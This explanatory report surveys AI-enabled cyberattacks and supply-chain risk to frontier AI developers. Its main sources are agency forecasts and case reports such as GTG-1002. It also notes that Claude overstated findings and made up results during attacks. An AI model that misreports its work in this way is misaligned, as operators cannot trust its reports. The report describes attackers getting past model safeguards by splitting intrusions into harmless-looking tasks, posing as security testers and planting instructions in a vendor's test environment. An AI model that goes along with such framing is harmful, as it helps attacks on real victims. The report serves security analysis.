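# AI-enabled cyberattacks and software supply-chain risk for frontier AI developers

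## Frontier AI developers and the software they depend on

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have two linked security problems. Attackers use their models to carry out AI-enabled attacks on other people, which are cyberattacks in which an AI model does part of the work. Attackers also target the companies themselves, often through the software supply chain, which is all the code, tools, services and people that a piece of software depends on before it reaches its user.

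On 31 March 2026, hackers who had hijacked a developer's account published two infected versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests. An automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies Mac applications, including ChatGPT, as OpenAI's. With that certificate, the attackers could have built fake OpenAI applications that Apple's devices would accept as real, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) by the news outlet Axios, which is unrelated to the library. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

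OpenAI traced its exposure to a misconfigured workflow, the kind of mistake any software company can make. The exposure did not require an attack on a model.

### The stages of a cyberattack

Most intrusions go through roughly the same stages. Attackers start with reconnaissance, looking for targets and ways in. They get in with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in the target's software. Then they move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions, until they reach what they came for and steal, lock or destroy it. ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that most security teams use, divides this sequence into 14 tactics.

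AI can help at all of these stages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which the company links to Russian state espionage, that used the company's Claude models throughout its attacks. The group chose each target itself, and used AI to identify the target's email and remote-access systems and search public sources for people to deceive. AI also helped it build and run the platform that tricked those people into giving up access to their email. Inside the victims' networks, AI ran commands, collected passwords and moved between systems under the group's direction, then extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents (models connected to software tools so that they can carry out a task over many steps) rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

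Some attackers get in through a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Finding one used to require scarce expertise. A Chinese-speaking group in the same report set Claude to search the software of network appliances continuously, and one such workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Attackers use AI more at some stages of an attack than at others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 69% of the accounts had asked for help building attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used AI to move through a network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with at least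 a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of that rise.

The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew enough about to classify their techniques, so it misses anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own computer. The percentages also don't measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, concludes that how far AI shortens an attacker's work depends on the target's complexity, the available tools, the operator's skill and how realistic the setting is.

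### The layers of the supply chain

Programmers usually rely on dependencies, pieces of software that a program needs in order to run or be built and that other people have usually written. Their tools download these automatically from package registries, public stores such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and each dependency tends to bring in more. To measure the scale of this for AI, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages. The system contains about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines from other packages for every line in the 48 projects themselves. No company runs exactly this system, and the counts understate its size because the researchers did not follow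 indirect dependencies in projects written in C and C++.

A company that installs a package trusts whoever controls the author's account and everyone whose code that author uses. Malicious code in the package can generally do anything the program running it is allowed to do. It might read saved passwords on a programmer's laptop, and it could do much more on a company's build servers.

Those servers belong to the build pipeline, or CI/CD, the automated system that assembles, tests, signs and publishes software. Signing attaches a cryptographic mark, made with a code-signing certificate, that devices check before they trust a program. The pipeline therefore holds the certificate, or access to it, along with credentials for registries and production systems. An attacker who takes over the pipeline can insert malicious code and still get a valid signature, because the legitimate system produced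 the software. As an example, Cesarano and Monperrus cite attackers' early 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a popular tool that passes requests to many companies' AI models. They add that one pipeline at an AI company may publish code, export models and deploy them, so a single takeover could affect all three steps.

Anthropic told investors that its AI models write a growing share of its code, and that misbehaviour by those models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Ordinary supply-chain checks verify that code came from an approved author, so they are of little use if that author is a misbehaving model.

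A frontier developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Developers often keep weights in data centres owned by cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they trust the host's staff and hardware, and its ability to keep customers' systems separate. An attacker who compromised the host could reach the weights, which is why developers set security levels for protecting them. Many cloud training and serving jobs also start from the same ready-made software images, such as those Nvidia publishes, and a harmful change to one image would spread to every job built on it.

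Developers also get training data from outsiders. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic crawls the public web, licenses data from third parties and generates some data with models. The report also records that the company would not name its five largest public sources. A developer that uses outside data trusts that nobody has planted material in it to give the model a hidden behaviour. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that put the cost of a practical attack on web-scale training data at $60.

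Such tampering would be hard to prove afterwards. An outsider can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from its source code and compare the result bit by bit. But two training runs of the same model produce different weights, even on the same machines, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. A checksum can confirm that a weights file has not changed since its developer published it, but it can't confirm how the developer trained the model.

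Model hubs distribute weights in the way that package registries distribute code. The largest is Hugging Face, where researchers in February 2024 found about a hundred models containing malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them. A developer that downloads an open-weight model, whether to compare it with its own or to build on it, trusts the uploader. Malicious code in the upload could run on the developer's machines, and hidden behaviour in the weights could carry over into models derived from them.

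Some outside evaluators and contractors can use models that the public cannot, and many hold API keys, secret strings that let a program use an online service, such as an AI model, at the key owner's expense. The developer trusts them to guard both. Anthropic describes a criminal group that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, causing the environment to reveal the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The group was seeking access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

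A developer's customers can lose data even when its own systems are intact, because they use a good deal of third-party software to reach its models. In October 2026, attackers compromised the AI tool LiteLLM again. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could access. Attackers can also reach customers through add-ons. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported a fraudulent extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor.

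Some customers buy from resellers, and some of those resellers are fake. Anthropic found one that advertised cheap access to Claude, sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. Other exposures take little skill to exploit. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) lists model servers that their owners left open without a password and configuration files that disclose API keys to anyone who requests them.

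### Attacks with AI, on AI developers and through them

News reports tend to use "AI security" for both attacks made with AI and attacks on AI developers, though the two are very different. The Russian group, for example, targeted ministries, embassies and drone makers, and an attack made with AI need not touch an AI company's systems. Attacks on AI developers may also not involve AI. OpenAI did not mention any use of AI by the attackers in its account of the Axios incident.

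An attack through an AI developer reaches customers by exploiting their trust in the developer. According to Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026), Microsoft's package for building AI agents, which gets about 41,000 downloads a week, shipped with code that steals credentials in November 2026. The package was a genuine Microsoft product, so customers made no mistake in installing it.

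An AI service can also cause harm without an attacker, by going down or by changing. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. OpenAI had published no record of what it had changed. Conventional software usually produces an error message when it breaks, but a model that has got worse at a task still returns plausible answers, so a business that depends on it may not notice for weeks.

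The categories overlap. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) described hackers who were stealing AI access tokens and using AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. Stolen access often links the two categories. Anthropic notes that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and that the activity then appears under the owner's name. Classifying each incident is still useful because the remedies differ. Tighter limits on what models will do would not have kept the poisoned library out of OpenAI's workflow, and better control of packages would not stop a phishing campaign run by a model.

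### What different kinds of evidence can show

Cyber agencies can describe trends across many victims because they draw on intelligence and incident reports that outsiders never see. Readers mostly have to trust the agencies' reasoning.

Case reports establish that something happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Anthropic warns that the cases it published in September 2026 "aren't typical misuse". An AI developer also sees only the part of an attack that passes through its own models. Most importantly, a case report cannot show what the same people would have managed without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February, found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in their operations, but largely for this reason it left open whether AI had made cyberattacks more numerous or more severe overall.

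Controlled tests come closest to measuring uplift, since researchers can set the same task with and without AI, or to different models, but they are less realistic than actual attacks. The same review notes that results from tests where a model can read the target's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden, and that most tests cover one skill rather than a whole attack. It mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved no challenges in a professional one. Models have improved a great deal since then, but higher scores do not make the tests more like defended networks.

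Forensic reports on compromised software can trace the cause to a single setting, but they are less reliable on what the attackers stole. OpenAI had to infer that its certificate had probably not leaked, partly from the timing of the malicious code. Because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, 49,000 downloads may mean far fewer victims.

Measurements of registries and models count places where an attack could start, such as the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's system, but not how many attackers will try. Trials of defences test a safeguard against attacks that the testers picked. Real attackers adapt, as the Russian group did whenever a security product caught its malware, so a safeguard that does well in a trial will probably do somewhat worse in use.

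## What cyber agencies say about attacks that use AI

National cyber agencies expect AI to make attacks faster and more frequent, mainly by speeding up methods that attackers already use. Their timescales range from a few months to about two years, and they publish little of the evidence behind these forecasts.

The most urgent warning came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six of the alliance's cyber agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months, and warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date just as fast. They gave no probabilities and cited no evidence. The statement calls on boards and executives to act, and most of it is familiar advice,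 such as installing security updates sooner and replacing unsupported software.

Singapore's agency had been more cautious in April. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (AD-2026-004, 2026) said that frontier models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, from months to hours. "Reportedly" suggests that the agency was passing on results from others, whom it did not name. The agency had no indication yet that anyone was misusing this ability. New Zealand's agency named Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, so that model probably explains some of the agencies' concern. Switzerland's agency, which belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor the EU, published *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) on 1 May after a growing number of enquiries from officials,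 businesses and the public. It concluded that advanced models help researchers find flaws quickly, and that others can misuse them to develop malware.

The Threat Landscape 2025 report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. ENISA saw groups using commercial language models, and retrained or jailbroken ones such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, to automate deceptive messages and build malicious tools faster, according to Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*.

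ENISA says that AI-supported phishing makes up more than 80% of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) worldwide, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe*. The incidents in ENISA's own data were attacks on EU organisations, so the worldwide figure must come at least partly from another source. "AI-supported" could also mean as little as a model correcting an email's grammar, so the figure is a poor guide to how much AI helps attackers.

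The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes more detailed forecasts. When it released *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, a minister said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The NCSC published its conclusions but not the underlying intelligence, saying only that it combines classified material with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. A newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), uses the same kinds of sources and forecasts to 2028.

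### The scale of probability terms

People understand words such as "likely" very differently. UK intelligence analysts therefore use a fixed scale, the PHIA probability yardstick, in which each term stands for an approximate range of probabilities, with gaps between the ranges. PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts across government. The NCSC used six of the seven terms in its May 2025 assessment.

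| Term | Probability | Judgement in the May 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | (not used) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar ones |
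| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI-enabled tools give more states and other groups the means to break into systems |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI increases attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes |

These terms express only how probable an event is. UK analysts can rate their confidence in the evidence separately, as high, moderate or low, but the NCSC gave no such ratings in this assessment.

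In June 2026 the NCSC judged that attackers would "likely" use AI at scale against known flaws in older infrastructure technology by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. On 8 July the government told Parliament that the NCSC considered such attacks "highly likely", as EconoTimes reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The two terms are next to each other on the scale, but "likely" means 55–75% and "highly likely" means at least 80%. The NCSC may have raised its estimate, or an official may have paraphrased it loosely.

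Officials also give warnings in terms that aren't on the scale. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That phrase has no percentage attached, so nobody will be able to score the warning's accuracy later.

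### New attacks or faster old ones

Cyber agencies mostly expect AI to make existing kinds of attack faster. In May 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than by creating new ones. Horne still held that view in November 2026, when he blamed the growing danger on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years and that attackers could now find at far greater scale. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, also says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals.

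Recent incidents are consistent with this. In the year to August 2026, most successful attacks on UK organisations used known flaws, stolen passwords or social engineering (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a victim can often work out how an attacker got in without being able to tell whether a model helped.

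Attacks on AI systems themselves are the main exception. The NCSC warned in 2025 that companies were giving attackers another way in by connecting models to their data and internal systems. One technique is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that a model will read. The NCSC added that developers racing to release a leading model might put speed ahead of security. ENISA reported that attacks on the AI supply chain were rising. In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, said it expects supply-chain attacks to spread beyond code dependencies to the connections between online services.

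### Who gains most

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC predicted that the most capable attackers would gain the most from AI. In the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. Skilled criminals would probably find ways around those models' safeguards and sell them as a service. This would help novices, hackers for hire and political activists, whose capabilities were low to begin with, mostly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

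The Five Eyes heads put more weight on weaker attackers. They wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and did not distinguish between kinds of attacker. The two positions are compatible, since a beginner can improve a lot and still be far less dangerous than a state.

In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC again put states first. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure (services such as power and water whose failure would endanger a society), and judged it highly likely that China intends to. The NCSC also considered it highly likely that by 2028 China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations, and that by then attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack (one that locks files until the victim pays) on UK critical infrastructure.

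States may not keep their lead in AI-enabled attacks for long. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two OpenAI models had broken into a well-secured simulated network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because they trail the frontier by an estimated four to six months. Developers cannot monitor or ban attackers who run such models themselves.

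### Whether attackers or defenders gain sooner

In 2024 the NCSC wrote in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* that it expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. In late 2026 it took a similar but more conditional position, arguing that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but that they will only realise this advantage with investment and clear direction. The Five Eyes heads were more pessimistic about timing. They wrote that AI would improve defence "over time" but was already helping attackers.

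Attackers have a timing advantage because they can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, while defenders have to wait for the software's maker to write a fix and then have to install it. According to the NCSC, even attackers linked to states often get in through flaws that already have a fix, because the victim has been slow to install it. AI that finds flaws faster will therefore do little for an organisation that takes weeks to install updates.

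So far, AI's clearest effects have been on defenders' work. Horne said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The UK government planned a four-week trial of frontier AI on its own networks. The trial found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical, and officials extended it to live systems. Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. A rise may not show in the data yet, because victims can take months to discover a break-in.

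Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at Surrey University, warned that attackers would find flaws first if defenders could not use advanced models. The NCSC had forecast in 2025 that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In January 2024 the NCSC said in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Its incident counts do not show a rise. Its team handled 430 incidents in the year covered by its 2024 review, while 337 needed its support in the year to August 2026. The number it classed as nationally significant fell from 204 in its 2025 review to 80 in its 2026 review.

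That fall is weak evidence. In April 2026 Horne described the number of nationally significant incidents as "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*, so the NCSC may have changed how it classifies them. The counts also leave out the many smaller attacks that victims never report to the agency, where automation would probably have the most effect. The forecast was almost impossible to disprove with the data that the NCSC publishes.

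In May 2025, the NCSC thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits. The surge of fixes in 2026 supports that forecast. The agency was also almost certain that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which had already shrunk to days. It now advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. That advice reflects the agency's beliefs about how fast attackers move, but doesn't measure their speed.

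Later evidence has challenged the forecast on automation the most. The NCSC wrote that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had compromised its hardest simulated network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no security team to notice or respond. An attack on a defended organisation would be harder, so the result does not disprove the forecast. But the forecast's reasoning looks dated, because the NCSC had assumed that the most advanced uses of AI would need a state's resources, and these were commercial models.

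If an event that the NCSC called "unlikely" happened, that would not prove the agency had judged badly. "Unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, so about three in ten such events should happen. Judging the agency's accuracy would take dozens of forecasts with definite outcomes, and most of its judgements are too broad to be clearly right or wrong.

In its December post, the NCSC said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, which would include its own May 2025 assessment. It cautioned that AISI's result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards.

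### The open letter of August 2026

AI companies have issued similar warnings. On 27 August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 signatories to an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The AI developers who signed were warning that attackers might soon use the developers' own technology against organisations from hospitals to technology firms.

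These companies sell AI models, and some also sell security products, so they stand to gain if the warning frightens organisations into buying AI to defend themselves. A developer that describes its models as dangerous is also advertising how capable they are.

In the signatories' defence, government agencies that don't sell AI models had given much the same warning two months before the letter, and AISI's later test supported it. Signing the letter could also hurt the companies, since admitting that their products may help attack hospitals makes regulation and lawsuits more likely.

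However, the agencies are not fully independent sources. The NCSC uses industry knowledge in its assessments, and Singapore's advisory relied on reports of what the models could do. Agencies also have an interest in protecting their budgets. The UK has set aside £70 million for a new NCSC centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Test results are therefore better evidence for the warning than the number of signatories. An organisation can accept the warning without buying anything from the signatories, because most of what the agencies recommend, such as faster updates and fewer systems exposed to the internet, does not require AI.

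## Reported attacks in which AI did part of the work

Most public evidence of AI-enabled attacks comes from companies whose models or products the attackers used. The companies publish it either as case reports, which follow one group through one operation, or as counts of activity across many accounts. Case reports show what some attackers have managed to do with AI, and counts give a rough idea of what attackers usually ask it to do. Any claims in either about how much AI helped the attackers are investigators' estimates.

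### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. Over ten days, it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

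The group had built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source security-testing programs. The framework divided each intrusion into small tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing defences.

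An operator began by entering a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported what it had found. If the operator approved an attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords, worked out which systems they opened and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Operators also decided whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into the target's systems, and which data to take. Claude kept detailed notes throughout, so the operators could resume an attack after a break. Anthropic found signs that the operators also handed access to other teams.

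Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It based these estimates on the pattern and pace of requests, which reached several per second, far faster than a person could type. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

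The percentages appear to leave out the work of building the framework. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the framework and that it was the hardest part of the system. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. This estimate, an experienced investigator's guess, is the closest thing to an uplift figure for GTG-1002.

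Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Criticism of the GTG-1002 report

Some researchers and AI practitioners dismissed the account as exaggerated or even "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that existing security products could detect. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as internet addresses and file names) that let other defenders check whether the same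 group has attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done equally well. She also wanted to know how often people had stepped in and how reliable the model's output was. Her questions are central to measuring uplift, because attackers automated scanning and password testing long before language models existed.

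Others questioned the motives of Anthropic or the hackers. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator worried by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Anthropic did use the report to argue that defenders need models like Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could run their own. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed.

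Klein's evidence for a Chinese link included overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he could not disclose. China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking.

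MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists the group's techniques, but its descriptions come from Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent evidence that the attacks happened as described.

### Three operations from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic assesses uplift by how AI changed an attacker's speed, scale and depth. In three of the cases, the work was divided between people and AI in quite different ways.

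**GTG-20006**, a Russian espionage group, used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was especially interested in drones. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design and suppliers, and found details of an unannounced product. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa.

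The operators chose the targets and adjusted the written instructions for their AI workflows. The workflows registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and monitored for successful break-ins. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files without human involvement.

Anthropic claims that AI helped the attackers in this case mainly by making them faster. A new detection used to force attackers to rebuild their tools by hand, which gave defenders some time. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", a group like this can now rebuild its tools faster than defenders can write detections. It gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how many security products the new version evaded.

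**GTG-10007** is the Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for zero-days. It targeted about fifty organisations, including companies and government agencies. At least two of its operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one had applied for an offensive security job at a Chinese company. Anthropic says only that the two students were among the operators, but CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes them as running the whole operation.

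The group's automated research continued while its members were away. AI agents examined the software of security products and network appliances, suggested possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in a lab. Members mostly developed these workflows and used the results. They also carried out intrusions themselves, all against victims in China, with an AI assistant that searched networks and collected passwords.

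The group took student data from an education technology company and reached a retailer's live systems. It also obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It found several previously unknown flaws in one major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. It also found a dozen or more flaws in network appliances in a month, but Anthropic describes these only as possible zero-days. Anthropic argues that AI eased the shortages of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them, which used to hold attackers back. It does not estimate how many flaws the same people would have found without AI.

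**The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates**, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, wanted money. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The affiliates seem to have worked separately, with their own tools. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

Another affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Login tokens let a program act as a signed-in user. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a separate attack on a software provider, an affiliate took data from thousands of customer organisations. Claude helped it understand the provider's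 systems and build tools to copy data in bulk. Securing their own networks would not have protected the data those customers had stored with the provider.

The affiliates typically gave AI a broad goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it work until it finished. They often did not understand the victim's systems, but they made the business decisions, such as whom to extort. In one case they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic presents such speeds as uplift, but a skilled team with ready-made scripts can also move quickly through a badly protected cloud account, and Anthropic does not compare the two.

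Some affiliates also ran their attacks using AI keys stolen from victims. A lone French-speaking hacktivist in the same report did the same for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations. Anthropic sees this as a sign that one person can now do what used to take a team.

Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises in its report, so more automation did not always mean more harm. Attackers mostly relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched devices.

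### Cases reported by Microsoft and Google

GTG-20006 has the best outside corroboration of the three. On 31 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an espionage campaign it called CaptiveCrunch. The attackers took control of guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues in several countries and showed travellers fake software updates that contained malware. Microsoft attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments say belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic links GTG-20006 to the same group and says it compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi vendors. The security company ReliaQuest had described some of the activity on 23 July.

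Microsoft said that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations. Its only specific evidence for this was a data-stealing script with tidy, explanatory comments, which suggested that a model might have helped write it. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its view of AI's role may draw on theirs. Its analysis of the malware and the compromised networks is stronger evidence because it shows that the campaign reached real victims.

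In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google's discovery may have stopped them. Mistakes in their implementation probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

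Google inferred AI's involvement from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It did not see the criminals using a model, and doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini, but it had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote at least some of it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script. Google's other argument is that the flaw was a logic error, a kind that language models find more easily than traditional scanners do.

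Google has also reported attacks that relied much more on agents. In one, a criminal took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to plan, build and run a mass password-stealing campaign in under six hours. The criminal gave a coding chatbot a simple prompt and written instructions, and the agents did the scanning and fixed problems as they arose. The campaign captured thousands of other organisations' credentials, according to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*.

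On 16 November 2026, Google described an attack that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out with a system named exploit_agent, and called it the first fully automated cyberattack. Google said that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Defenders who monitor their systems therefore have a chance to catch them.

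"Autonomous" is a loose term in these announcements. According to Mancini (2026), in The Hill's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, Google said that the threat had reached "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Anthropic had also claimed a first a year earlier, for an attack that AI "largely executed" without people. Which attack counts as the first depends on how much human involvement the definition allows, so it is more useful to ask which decisions people still made.

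### How well the GTG-1002 report has held up

Evidence now weighs against the argument, made by several sceptics in 2025, that AI agents could not carry out multi-step attacks without human input. The ShinyHunters affiliates left nearly all the work of a 34-hour theft to agents, Google has reported similar cases, and two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network without help in AISI's tests.

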